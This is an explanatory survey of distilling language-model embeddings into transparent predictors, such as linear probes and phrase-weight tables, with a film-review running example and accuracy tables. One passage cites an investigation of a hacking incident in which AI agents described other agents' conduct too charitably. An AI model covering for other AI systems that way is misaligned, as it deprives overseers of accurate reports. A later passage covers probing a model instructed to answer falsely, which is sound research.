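# Distilling language model embeddings into transparent predictors, and what transparency costs in accuracy

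## What is transferred, and what counts as an explanation

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict missing or upcoming words. To make a prediction, it converts text into long lists of numbers. A simple formula applied to those lists can often tell a favourable film review from a hostile one, but people can't interpret the numbers themselves. Researchers who want predictions they can understand therefore use the language model, called the teacher, to build a much simpler predictor, called the student. If the student is a short weighted sum, a small decision tree or a handful of rules, and its inputs have names, it is called a transparent predictor because a person can recompute every prediction by hand.

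Making a predictor simple enough to read supposedly makes it less accurate, because a simpler predictor must leave out more of the pattern in the data. Singh, Askari and colleagues (2022), in *Augmenting Interpretable Models with LLMs during Training*, start from the premise that transparent models often perform considerably worse than language models on text. Researchers disagree about how much of this performance gap is unavoidable.

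The task is to label a film review as positive or negative. The invented review "Spielberg's new film is long, and not good", which any human reader would label negative, shows most of what can go right and wrong.

### From a text to a vector

An embedding is a fixed-length list of numbers, called a vector, that a language model produces for a text. *On The Role of Pretrained Language Models in General-Purpose Text Embeddings* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) surveys dozens of open embedding models, whose vectors range from 312 to 4,096 numbers. Any one of these models produces vectors of the same length for the Spielberg review and a whole page of criticism, so standard statistical methods can take either as input.

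Getting to a fixed length takes some work. The model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token its own vector. Layer after layer, the network revises each token's vector in the light of other tokens. What comes out is one vector per token, not one per text, and a further step, pooling, has to combine them. Zhang and colleagues write the general recipe as

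$$x = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i x_i$$

where $x_i$ is the vector of the $i$-th token, $n$ is the number of tokens, and the weights $\alpha_i$ fix how much each token counts. Averaging, or mean pooling, sets every $\alpha_i$ to $1/n$. Last-token pooling sets $\alpha_n$ to 1 and all the others to 0.

The choice between averaging and last-token pooling depends on which tokens each vector can draw on. In an encoder model such as BERT, every token's vector can draw on the whole text, so averaging works well. In a decoder model, the kind behind today's chatbots, a token's vector can draw only on that token and the ones before it. The vector for "film" in the Spielberg review therefore contains no information about "not good", which comes later. Only the last token's vector can draw on the whole review, so last-token pooling is the usual choice for decoders. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026)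 gives Qwen3 Embedding as a current example.

A decoder's last vector is an awkward choice for a text's embedding. It is trained to predict the next token, and as *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) points out, that training does not require it to summarise a sentence. *Hierarchical Token Prepending* (2025) reports that last-token embeddings get sharply worse as texts grow longer, while averages over the tokens stay more stable. One fix is to prompt the model to express the text in a single word and take the vector at the end of the prompt. Another is to retrain the decoder so that each token can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones. A third is to leave the model unchanged and use the vectors (also called activations) from a middle layer, which often beats the final layer on embedding tasks. A single teacher can therefore produce several embeddings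 of the same text. Two students that use different layers of the same teacher have different inputs, so an explanation of one may not hold for the other.

A vector made for predicting text can help judge reviews because whether the writer liked the film affects which words come next, so a network that tracks the writer's attitude predicts better. In a clear early demonstration, *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network on 82 million Amazon product reviews to predict the next byte, roughly the next character, without any labels. One of the 4,096 numbers in the network's internal state tracked sentiment. A threshold on that number alone classified film reviews from the IMDB website with 92.30% accuracy, and a classifier on all 4,096 numbers reached 92.88%. When they held the number at its positive or negative extreme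 while the network wrote, it produced praise or complaint to match.

That network was trained only on reviews, and it had no noticeable advantage on a test of distinguishing subjective sentences from objective ones. Later language models were trained on far more varied text, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the general usefulness of modern embeddings to this broad pretraining. Later models also tend to spread a concept across many coordinates. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) found that models of the GPT-2 and Pythia families represent sentiment mostly along one direction, a weighted combination of many coordinates. Individual coordinates remain unreadable even though the information is there, and every method for making embeddings legible has to deal with this.

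### Two senses of distillation

In its original sense, distillation means copying. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, proposed to think of what a network has learned as a mapping from inputs to outputs, separate from the particular parameters that carry it out. On that view a smaller network with the same outputs has the same knowledge. They train the student on the teacher's probabilities, because these carry more than bare labels do. A human labels the Spielberg review negative and stops there. A teacher might put the chance of "positive" at 0.15 for that review and at 0.01 for "a waste of two hours", and the student can learn from the difference. Fang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation*, give the standard quantity to minimise for a text $x$ with true label $y$:

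$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}(p_S(x), y) + \lambda\, D_{\text{KL}}(p_T(x) \,\|\, p_S(x))$$

The first term grows when the student's probabilities $p_S$ give the true label a low probability. The second grows as $p_S$ moves further from the teacher's probabilities $p_T$, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. In a test on handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' small network made 146 errors when it learned from labels alone and 74 when it also matched the teacher, which made 67.

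The copy can be a model that people can read. In *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, Frosst and Hinton (2017) trained decision trees to classify digits. Trees trained on the labels alone reached at most 94.45% accuracy, while one also trained on the predictions of a 99.21% accurate network reached 96.76%. Frosst and Hinton meant the tree to replace the network. In *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (2018), the student is a sum of one contribution per input, and it copies the teacher in order to explain it. For both purposes, the natural score for a copy is fidelity, which is how often the student gives the same output as the teacher, whether or not that output is right.

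Most work on turning language models into readable predictors uses a looser kind of transfer. The language model supplies raw material, such as features that describe a text, weights for phrases, or ready-made rules, and the researcher fits the student to real labels. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) have a language model write classification rules as short programs, then keep and weight the rules according to how they perform on labelled examples. They describe this as distilling the model's knowledge "in a data-guided way". The student receives background knowledge, for example that "dreary" and "tedious" mean much the same, without the teacher having to classify any reviews.

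A student trained to copy its teacher succeeds even when it repeats the teacher's mistakes. A student trained on labels is scored on accuracy instead, so its predictions can differ from the teacher's, and they should when the teacher is wrong and the labels are good. A correct explanation of how this second student works may therefore not apply to the teacher.

Some systems combine the two. In *Interpretable AI with Local Distillation* (2026), a black-box teacher guides the fit of a small linear model around each new case, and only the linear model makes the prediction. In *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024) have a language model answer yes/no questions about a text, then fit a regression from the answers to recordings of brain activity. Answering 674 questions per text is slow, so they also trained a smaller network to copy the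 answers, and it matched the language model's answers 88.5% of the time.

### Whether the language model is still needed at prediction time

The main methods differ in whether a finished student requires running the language model again on each new review.

| Method | What the language model supplies | Needed for each new text? |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe: a linear or logistic regression on the embedding | The embedding of the whole text | Yes |
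| Sparse autoencoder (SAE) features: a second network rewrites the embedding as a long vector with few nonzero entries | The embedding that the second network rewrites | Yes |
| Yes/no questions | An answer to each question about the text | Yes |
| Concept bottleneck: a model scores named concepts, and the prediction uses only the scores | The scores | Yes, if a language model does the scoring |
| Phrase table: one fixed weight per phrase | Embeddings of phrases, from which the weights come | No |
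| Rules and trees | Rules, or phrases to test for | No |

With a phrase table, anyone can find "not good" in the Spielberg review, look up its weight and add it to the total. The language model is used only earlier, during fitting. Readers may not know why "not good" has exactly that weight, but they can follow every step from the review to the verdict. A probe's final sum is just as simple, but nobody can compute its inputs by hand, and those inputs change if the supplier replaces the language model. SAE features come with descriptions, which help a reader only as far as they are accurate. Answers to questions fall somewhere in between, I think closer to the phrase table, because a reader can check the answer to "Does the reviewer complain about the length?" against the review, though not how the model produced it.

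Dropping the language model also saves time or memory, often by more than a thousandfold according to Singh and colleagues. Trust can be another reason, since a person can read a simple text pattern once and know what it will catch. Kumar and colleagues cite a 2026 investigation by the evaluation group METR into a hacking incident that involved AI agents. The investigators had AI agents help design simple text patterns for sorting messages instead of letting agents sort the messages directly. The same investigation found that agents tended to describe other agents' conduct too charitably.

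### Three things an explanation may be about

When a student model is distilled from a teacher, "the explanation" of a prediction can mean at least three things: how the student computed it, how the teacher represents the text, or what causes the outcome in the real world.

Suppose the student is a table with one weight per word, derived from a language model's embeddings. In one review, the weights are +1.0 for "Spielberg", +0.7 for "good", −0.5 for "not", −0.4 for "long", and zero for every other word. They add up to 0.8. The logistic function $1/(1+e^{-s})$ converts this sum $s$ into a probability of 0.69, so the student labels the review positive. The explanation is that "Spielberg" and "good" outweighed "not" and "long", which is an exact and complete account of the student's computation.

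The student's table of word weights is probably wrong as an account of how the teacher works. The student looks up "good" by itself, whereas a language model processes it in context, including a "not" that comes before it. Tigges and colleagues followed 27 examples of negation through the layers of a small GPT-2 model. At the negated word, the position along the sentiment direction flipped between the first layer and the tenth in 78% to 100% of cases, depending on how they had estimated the direction. Such models can also store sentiment at commas, which a table of word weights would not reveal. On one-sentence film reviews, removing the sentiment direction reduced a Pythia model's above-chance accuracy by 76%, and removing it only at commas reduced that accuracy by 36%.

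When a student predicts a property from the teacher's embeddings, this shows that the information can be extracted, but not that the teacher uses it. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) questions the common assumption that if a simple model can predict a property from embeddings, the language model must have internalised that property. Testing whether the teacher uses the information requires intervening on the teacher, as Tigges and colleagues did. This is one of several tests of faithfulness, the match between an explanation and what produced a prediction.

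The explanation also fails as an account of the world, because it treats "Spielberg" as evidence that a review is favourable. In *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*, Wang and Culotta (2020) describe a real film-review classifier that gave the name a strongly positive weight because many of his films get good reviews. They count a word as genuine evidence if, all else being equal, one would expect it to be a determining factor in the label. "Spielberg" fails this test. They matched a favourable sentence about "the direction of spielberg" with a similar one about "the direction of kevin", which was also favourable. Such weights often don't reduce measured accuracy, since the same coincidences hold in the test data, but they do harm once the data shift. In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and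 Lipton (2019) asked people to edit reviews just enough to reverse the verdict, and classifiers trained on the originals failed on the edited versions. In *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, Wang and Culotta (2020) report that the accuracy of simple word-weight classifiers dropped by 10% to 37% on edited film and book reviews.

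The word "long" may really count against a review, but the weights in the table can't show whether this writer disliked the film because of its length, since that is a fact about the writer.

The right kind of explanation depends on its use. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue this for Shapley values in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. Shapley values divide a prediction among its inputs by averaging what each input adds over every order in which the inputs could become known. An applicant whom a bank turns down needs to know what the bank's model did, while a biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response cares little about one particular model. Chen and colleagues compare two versions of the method on a linear model of mortality that uses age, income, blood pressure and waist size but not body mass index. The version that is true to the model gives body mass index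 exactly zero, while the version that is true to the data gives it a share because it is correlated with inputs the model does use. Neither number shows what would happen to a person's risk if their body mass index changed. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues more generally that most such attributions become causal effects only under assumptions about how the data arose, which researchers rarely state.

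## Linear probes on dense embeddings

The most direct student model is a linear probe, which uses the embedding unchanged. It multiplies each number in the vector by a weight, adds up the products and converts the total into a probability. A linear probe takes little compute and is hard to outperform. On the 113 datasets in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), sparse autoencoder (SAE) features did not consistently do better.

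### Fitting a probe

To build a probe for film reviews, a researcher runs each labelled review through the language model and stores its embedding. The language model itself does not change. Gao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RAPTOR*, lay out a careful version of the remaining steps. They keep about 20% of the examples for the final test and 16% for validation, and train on the other 64%. They standardise each coordinate, subtracting its training mean and dividing by its training standard deviation, so that a few coordinates with a wide range don't dominate. Then they find the weights $w$ and intercept $b$ that minimise

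$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^\top x_i+b)}\right)+\frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2$$

where $x_i$ is the standardised embedding of review $i$, and $y_i$ is +1 for a favourable review and −1 for a hostile one. The first term grows when the score $w^\top x_i+b$ has the wrong sign, and it grows most for confident mistakes. The second term is a squared penalty that keeps the weights small, and $\lambda$ sets its strength.

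Without the penalty, the problem often has no solution. When an embedding has as many coordinates as there are labelled examples, some weighted sum of them usually separates the training examples perfectly. Each doubling of the weights and intercept then lowers the loss, so no finite values minimize it. Gao and colleagues therefore fit the probe at a series of penalty strengths, keep the strength with the highest validation accuracy, and refit on the training and validation data together. At the best layer of each of six language models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, their probes classified film-review sentences from the STSA dataset with 93.2% to 94.8% accuracy. Across their six datasets, tuning the penalty raised accuracy by about three percentage points on average compared with a fixed penalty.

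Accuracy depends on the cut-off that turns scores into labels. Many researchers therefore report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 on average. Suppose a probe gives three favourable reviews scores of 2.1, 0.8 and −0.3, and two hostile reviews scores of 0.1 and −1.2. There are six ways to pair a favourable review with a hostile one, and the favourable review scores higher in five of them, so the AUC is 0.83.

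### Why nobody can read the weights

A person could confirm the probe's verdict on the Spielberg review by doing all 4,096 multiplications by hand, but this would give them 4,096 contributions from unnamed coordinates. Inventing names wouldn't help much, because the probe would work equally well with entirely different coordinates.

To see this, take a rotation matrix $R$, which turns vectors without changing their lengths or the angles between them, so that $R^\top R=I$. Rotate every embedding, and rotate the weights in the same way:

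$$(Rw)^\top(Rx)=w^\top R^\top R\,x=w^\top x$$

Rotating the embeddings and the probe's weights together leaves every review's score unchanged. The weights also keep their overall length, so the penalty doesn't favour either version. With two coordinates, an embedding of (3, 1) and weights of (2, 0) give a score of 6, and only the first coordinate seems to matter. After a 45-degree rotation, the embedding is (1.41, 2.83), the weights are (1.41, 1.41), and the score is still 6, but both coordinates seem to matter equally. A rotation could likewise spread the single number that tracked sentiment in Radford and colleagues' network over all 4,096 coordinates without changing any prediction. Standardising depends on the choice of axes, so a probe refitted after a rotation may differ slightly, but this doesn't make its coefficients more meaningful.

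Weights can mislead even when every input has a clear name. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, showed this for brain recordings, with an example that carries over directly. Let $s$ be the writer's attitude and $d$ the length of the review, which here is just noise. One input mixes the two and the other contains only length:

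$$x_1=s+d,\qquad x_2=d$$

The difference $x_1-x_2$ recovers the attitude exactly, so the best weights are (1, −1). The second input, $x_2$, has nothing to do with attitude, and its weight only cancels the noise in $x_1$. It would therefore be wrong to read the negative weight as evidence that a high $x_2$ marks a hostile review. An input that is almost useless on its own can even get the larger weight. In another of Haufe and colleagues' examples, the best weights are in the ratio 1 to 2, although the second input alone has a correlation of only 0.04 with the class, compared with 0.83 for the first input and 0.92 for the weighted sum.

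Their correction multiplies the weights by the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\Sigma_x$, and divides by the variance of the probe's score:

$$a=\frac{\Sigma_x w}{\operatorname{Var}(w^\top x)}$$

Each entry of $a$ measures how strongly one input varies together with the score. If attitude has variance 1, length has variance 4 and the two are independent, the example works out as

$$\Sigma_x w=\begin{pmatrix}5&4\\4&4\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1\\-1\end{pmatrix}=\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}$$

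which correctly gives length nothing. Reading the weights directly is safe only when the inputs are uncorrelated, a condition that Haufe and colleagues say brain data hardly ever meet. Neuroscientists still use the correction, as in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*.

The corrected vector has a different meaning from the weights, and it predicts less accurately. For a least-squares fit with two classes, it points from the average hostile embedding to the average favourable one. Gao and colleagues built a classifier from that difference of averages, and at the best layers it was about four percentage points less accurate than their penalised probe. On a dense embedding, the corrected vector's coordinates still have no names, and the vector rotates with the embedding space.

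### Reading a probe through texts

Rotation doesn't change the scores, so a common way to interpret a probe is to sort texts by score and read those at the top and bottom. If the top twenty reviews are all enthusiastic, the probe has probably picked up enthusiasm, but if they also tend to be short and to mention Spielberg, the reader can't tell from the list which of these properties raised the scores. Reading the extremes also reveals little about texts near the cut-off, where most mistakes happen and where a mixed review like the Spielberg one may well fall.

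Texts with misleading obvious cues are more informative. *Structured but Silent* (2026) tests probes that predict what kind of capability a user's request calls for, using 220 requests with misleading wording. Probes on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B got the contested property right in 79.1% of cases, against about 62% for a classifier on n-grams (sequences of consecutive words) and for one on ordinary sentence embeddings. The probes therefore used something beyond the wording cues those baselines could use, but the test doesn't identify what.

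It is sometimes possible to divide a score among the words of a text. If the embedding is an average of token vectors, the probe's score is an average too:

$$w^\top x=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}w^\top x_i$$

When a linear probe takes the average of the token vectors as input, each token contributes an exact share of the score. For logistic regression on word embeddings, *Explaining word embeddings with perfect fidelity* (2024) proves that its method's explanations match the model exactly. In a language model, however, the vector for "good" in "not good" may reflect the "not", in which case part of the share credited to "good" belongs to "not". With last-token pooling, the probe receives only one vector, so its score can't be divided among tokens this way.

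### What a probe's accuracy shows

The test score is enough for someone who only wants reviews labelled, but it is less clear whether it also shows what the language model has learned. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether the probe might have learned the task by itself. They fitted probes to tag words by part of speech, using vectors from ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag and fitted the same probes to those tags. A probe can learn random tags only by memorising words, so they subtracted the control accuracy from the real accuracy and called the difference selectivity.

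A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second, but lower selectivity.

Other researchers objected to the control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text but always has the same tag in the control, so the control rewards pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialised model. The control score therefore depends on the vectors as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

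Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measured how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. Imagine sending someone the labels when they already have the embeddings. A probe that predicts the labels well makes the message shorter. In the "online" version, the sender transmits a first block of $n_1$ labels without a model, trains a probe on them, uses it to compress the next block, retrains on everything sent so far, and continues. With $K$ possible labels, the total length in bits is

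$$L=n_1\log_2 K+\sum_{j=2}^{m}\;\sum_{i\in B_j}\log_2\frac{1}{q_{j-1}(y_i\mid x_i)}$$

where $B_j$ is the $j$-th of $m$ blocks, and $q_{j-1}(y_i\mid x_i)$ is the probability that a probe trained on all the earlier blocks gives to the true label of example $i$. A pattern that a few examples reveal gives a short message. On ELMo's lowest layer, a neural-network probe scored higher on random tags than on real ones, 96.3% against 93.7%, but the random tags took 302 kilobits to send and the real ones 173.

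Researchers still use both ideas and now adapt the controls to the shortcut they suspect. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a probe could separate successful hidden states from failed ones by using their positions in the text, so the control shuffles labels only among states at the same position. The real probes' AUC was higher than the control's by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another.

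A group at the University of Hamburg has argued more broadly against treating prediction as explanation. *LLMs Explain't*, a post-mortem from January 2026, describes two failed attempts to find out how language models represent abstraction, such as the relation between "Labradoodle" and "dog". One examined attention weights, which set how much each token draws on the others. It failed because a token's vector becomes a mixture of many tokens by the middle layers. The other predicted properties of words from their embeddings. Herasimchyk, Abdelhalim and colleagues (2025) report those experiments in more detail in *Prediction is not Explanation*.

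The embeddings are BERT's vectors for single words at layer 0, before the network has processed any context. The properties come from three datasets. In the McRae dataset (541 nouns) and the Buchanan dataset (4,436 words), people listed properties of concepts, for example that a raven is a bird. Each concept has only a few of the thousands of possible properties. The Binder dataset has ratings of about 535 concepts on 62 dimensions, such as taste or brightness. The group used two models, a linear regression that first compresses the embeddings to between 20 and 80 dimensions and a small neural network. The two performed almost identically.

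They then repeated the experiment with altered targets. In the shuffled version, each concept in the two listed datasets keeps the same number of properties, but the properties are random. To find a ceiling, they predicted each table of properties from itself. The McRae and Buchanan scores are F1, which combines the share of the top ten predicted properties that are correct with the share of the true properties that those ten include. The Binder score is a rank correlation.

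| Dataset | Real properties | Ceiling, real | Shuffled properties | Ceiling, shuffled | Random numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.01 |
| Buchanan | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Binder | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 0.01 |

*LLMs Explain't* describes the shuffled scores as nearly the same as the real ones, but they are only a third to two fifths as high. The argument from the ceilings is stronger. Even a perfect source of information scores only 0.27 on McRae, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum, and comparing McRae with Buchanan can't show which properties BERT represents better.

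Herasimchyk and colleagues also gave concepts false categories, so that a raven might become a fruit or a building, and the McRae score fell only from 0.25 to 0.23. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a concept has 13 properties on average and all the others stayed correct. Their result with nonsense targets is harder to dismiss. When they replaced each Binder rating with the difference in length between the concept's name and the dimension's name, the rank correlation fell only from 0.74 to 0.71. They suspect that the many tied ranks are responsible. Length rankings are also similar for words of similar length, so predicting a typical ranking for every word might score well.

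Herasimchyk and colleagues distinguished real ratings from meaningless data with a different measure, which checks how many of a concept's ten nearest neighbours the predictions preserve. On Binder, the real ratings scored 0.56, the name lengths 0.30 and the random numbers 0.19. The researchers conclude that the method recovers which concepts resemble each other, but not which properties they share.

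A search by title found no published reply. The finding probably matters less for a film-review probe, which has two labels and can have thousands of examples. In the McRae data, 67% of the properties each belong to only one concept, so no model could learn them from other concepts. A review probe fitted to shuffled labels should score an AUC of about 0.5 on new reviews, because memorising the training reviews doesn't help with new ones. The Spielberg problem would remain, since shuffling breaks the link between the labels and all cues, both false and real.

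### Whether the language model uses what a probe finds

A probe can pass all these controls and still find information that the language model does not use. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) looks at trials in which a model picked the wrong answer from about 50 candidates. In one setting, a linear probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9% of them.

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) trace part of the problem to how researchers fit probes. They gave Llama-2-7B the names of people born between 1900 and 1999 and fitted linear regressions to predict year of birth from its activations. To test a probe, they took two people, say one born in the 1920s and one in the 1980s, and replaced the first person's activation along the probe's direction with the second person's. If the model uses that direction, its predicted decade for the first person should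 move towards the 1980s.

A probe without a penalty fitted the birth years best, with an error of 0.07 against 0.25 for a penalised probe. But swapping activations along the unpenalised probe's direction left the predicted decade as far from the target as making no swap, with an error of 13.7. Swapping along the penalised probe's direction cut that error to 7.1, close to the 6.4 for a direction trained to make the swaps work.

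The formula for the weights explains the difference. Along any one of the principal directions, the uncorrelated axes along which the activations vary, the probe's weight is

$$w_v=\frac{\operatorname{cov}_{vf}}{\sigma_v^2+\lambda/n}$$

where $\operatorname{cov}_{vf}$ is the covariance between the activations along that direction and the target, and $\sigma_v^2$ is the variance of the activations along it. If the activations barely vary in some direction, dividing a tiny accidental covariance by an even tinier variance gives an enormous weight. The penalty prevents this by keeping the divisor above $\lambda/n$. As the penalty grows, the weights become proportional to the covariances themselves, which is the corrected vector of Haufe and colleagues. In Llama-2-7B the swaps worked best at a penalty between the two extremes.

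Validation data may not reveal the problem. The unpenalised probe did badly on new examples in Llama-2-7B. But in a small transformer trained on synthetic sequences, it predicted new examples about ten times more accurately than the penalised probe and still had no effect on the output. Emneby and colleagues therefore choose the penalty by its effect in swaps, whereas Gao and colleagues choose it by validation accuracy. The theory covers only numerical targets, while most probes, including those for film reviews, predict categories. The experiments include only one large language model.

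Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe that classifies statements as true or false from the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which had been instructed to answer falsely. They listed the SAE features whose directions best matched the probe's weights, which is one possible way to describe the probe in words. Of the top 100, only 12 were also among the 100 features to which the model's answer was most sensitive. Removing 16 features that ranked highly for both the probe and the model's answer changed that answer for 13% of statements, compared with 6% for 16 that ranked highly only for the probe and 1% for random features. On statements not used to choose the features, the first two figures were closer, at 12.2% and 8.5%. The features that match a probe's weights are thus a poor but not useless guide to what the model uses. Removing features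 chosen by a method that also considered how active each one was had a larger effect, changing 17.6% of answers.

Results from other models are mixed. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026), probes were informative in both Chameleon-7B and BAGEL, but intervening along the probe's direction had a clear effect only in Chameleon-7B. In *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026), probes recovered the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to the hidden state behind a sequence, and overwriting the activations along the probes' directions steered the language model's output.

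## Turning embeddings into a table of phrase weights

A probe on the embedding of a whole review can't show which phrases affected the review's score, because the language model has already mixed the words together. One solution is to embed each phrase separately and add up the vectors. A linear model fitted to the sum then gives each phrase a fixed score, so it can be written as a table.

Singh, Askari and colleagues (2023) call this method Aug-Linear in *Augmenting interpretable models with large language models during training*. They introduced it as *Emb-GAM* in the paper's 2022 preprint and called it Aug-GAM in a later revision of the preprint. A generalised additive model (GAM) adds up a separate function of each input. Here each phrase contributes only a fixed weight, so "linear" is more accurate.

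### From phrases to fixed scores

The researchers first split every labelled review into n-grams of whole words, so that a person can read each entry in the final table. They choose the maximum n-gram length by cross-validation, testing several lengths on held-out parts of the training data. BERT then processes each n-gram separately, and the average of the resulting token vectors is the n-gram's embedding. The sum of a review's n-gram embeddings gives one vector for the review. Finally, the researchers fit a logistic regression to these vectors, with the same squared penalty as a linear probe.

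If $x_1, x_2, \dots$ are the n-grams in a review, $\phi(x_i)$ is the embedding of the $i$-th one and $p$ is the probability that the review is positive, the model is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta+w^\top\sum_i\phi(x_i)=\beta+\sum_i w^\top\phi(x_i)$$

where $w$ is the weight vector and $\beta$ the intercept. The first form describes how the researchers fit the model, and the second how anyone can use it. Because $\phi(x_i)$ depends only on the phrase, $w^\top\phi(x_i)$ is a single number that stays the same in every review. The researchers compute it once for each phrase, store it in a table and can then discard the vectors.

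Take invented embeddings with two coordinates, weights $w=(2,-1)$ and an intercept of zero. The end of the Spielberg review contains three n-grams of up to two words:

| Phrase | Embedding | Score |
|---|---|---|
| not | (−0.1, 0.2) | 2 × (−0.1) − 0.2 = −0.4 |
| good | (0.7, −0.1) | 2 × 0.7 + 0.1 = 1.5 |
| not good | (−0.6, 0.5) | 2 × (−0.6) − 0.5 = −1.7 |

The scores add up to −0.6, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 0.35, so the model labels the words negative. Adding the embeddings first gives (0, 0.6), whose score is also −0.6. With single words only, the total would be 1.1 and the probability 0.75, so the model would label the words positive, the same mistake a table of word weights makes with "not good".

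In the phrase table, "good" contributes 1.5 wherever it appears, whereas its contribution in a linear probe on averaged token vectors depends on the surrounding words. Rotating the embedding space changes the coordinates of $w$ but not the phrase scores.

### What the language model adds to a phrase count

Phrase tables long predate language models. A plain n-gram model fits a separate weight for each phrase directly to the labels, but this works poorly because most phrases are rare. Singh and colleagues count 147,426 different three-word phrases in the training data of Rotten Tomatoes, a set of film-review sentences, and 93% of them occur only once. The model has to set the weight of such a phrase from a single review, and it learns nothing about phrases missing from the training data.

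Aug-Linear fits only as many weights as the embedding has coordinates, however many phrases there are. A rare phrase gets its score from what the model has learned about phrases with similar embeddings. For any two phrases $a$ and $b$,

$$|w^\top\phi(a)-w^\top\phi(b)|\le\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert\phi(a)-\phi(b)\rVert$$

so phrases with nearby embeddings must have similar scores. In the example the length of $w$ is about 2.24, and two phrases whose embeddings are 0.1 apart can differ by at most 0.22. If BERT places "dreary" near "tedious", then a review that contains one of them also teaches the model about the other. The penalty strengthens the effect by keeping $w$ short.

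The same formula can score new phrases. Singh and colleagues fitted a model to one-word and two-word phrases from SST2, another set of film-review data, then used it to score three-word phrases such as "not very amusing". They compared the scores with people's ratings of the phrases using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings agree completely. The correlation for three-word phrases was 0.71, compared with 0.49 for a plain model trained directly on three-word phrases. For one-word and two-word phrases it was 0.63, compared with 0.39 for a plain model.

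Overlap between phrases may explain part of this difference. Every review that contains "not good" also contains "not" and "good", so in a plain model the weight of "not good" only has to correct what the two words already contribute. It doesn't have to reflect what the phrase means. Aug-Linear computes the score from the phrase's embedding, which holds the same kind of information that a person uses to rate the phrase in isolation.

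Scoring a new phrase, however, requires running the language model again to embed it. To avoid using the model entirely, a user must either ignore unknown phrases or embed all the likely ones in advance. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>12</sup> three-word phrases, which is too many to embed.

### What separate embedding leaves out

A phrase's fixed score doesn't change with the words around it. Suppose a critic writes that a film is "not, for all its charm, good". The words "not" and "good" are too far apart to share a short n-gram, so the model adds their separate scores, −0.4 and 1.5, with no correction for the negation of "good". Unless other phrases lower the total enough, the model classifies the sentence as positive. A language model that processes the whole sentence would probably classify it correctly.

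Some words matter only in combination. In their brain-imaging data, Singh and colleagues found responses that seemed to require both "says" and either "me" or "you", which need not be close together in a sentence. They suggest adding terms for such distant pairs. Each pair would still have one readable score, but there are a great many possible pairs.

Embedding a phrase without its surrounding text also leaves ambiguous words unresolved. "Funny" gets one vector and therefore one score, whether the critic means that the jokes were amusing or that the sound was odd. Longer phrases such as "funny jokes" can resolve the ambiguity if they are in the table.

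### Accuracy on four datasets

Singh and colleagues tested the method on sentences from financial news, two film-review datasets and a set of tweets labelled by emotion. Before extracting the embeddings, they fine-tuned BERT on each dataset, continuing its training on the labelled examples. The revised preprint of *Emb-GAM* also gives results for BERT without this step. All figures are percentages of test examples classified correctly.

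| Dataset | Plain n-grams | Aug-Linear, BERT not fine-tuned | Aug-Linear, BERT fine-tuned | Fine-tuned BERT on the whole text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial Phrasebank | 85.0 | 84.1 | 92.8 | 98.0 |
| Rotten Tomatoes | 75.0 | 78.1 | 81.6 | 87.5 |
| SST2 | 82.8 | 82.8 | 86.9 | 92.4 |
| Emotion | 89.0 | 67.1 | 89.5 | 93.6 |

With a fine-tuned embedder, the table closed roughly half of the accuracy gap between plain n-grams and the black box on the first three datasets. On Emotion, it gained only half a point. Singh and colleagues think its tweets depend less on interactions between words, which would mean that longer phrases add little.

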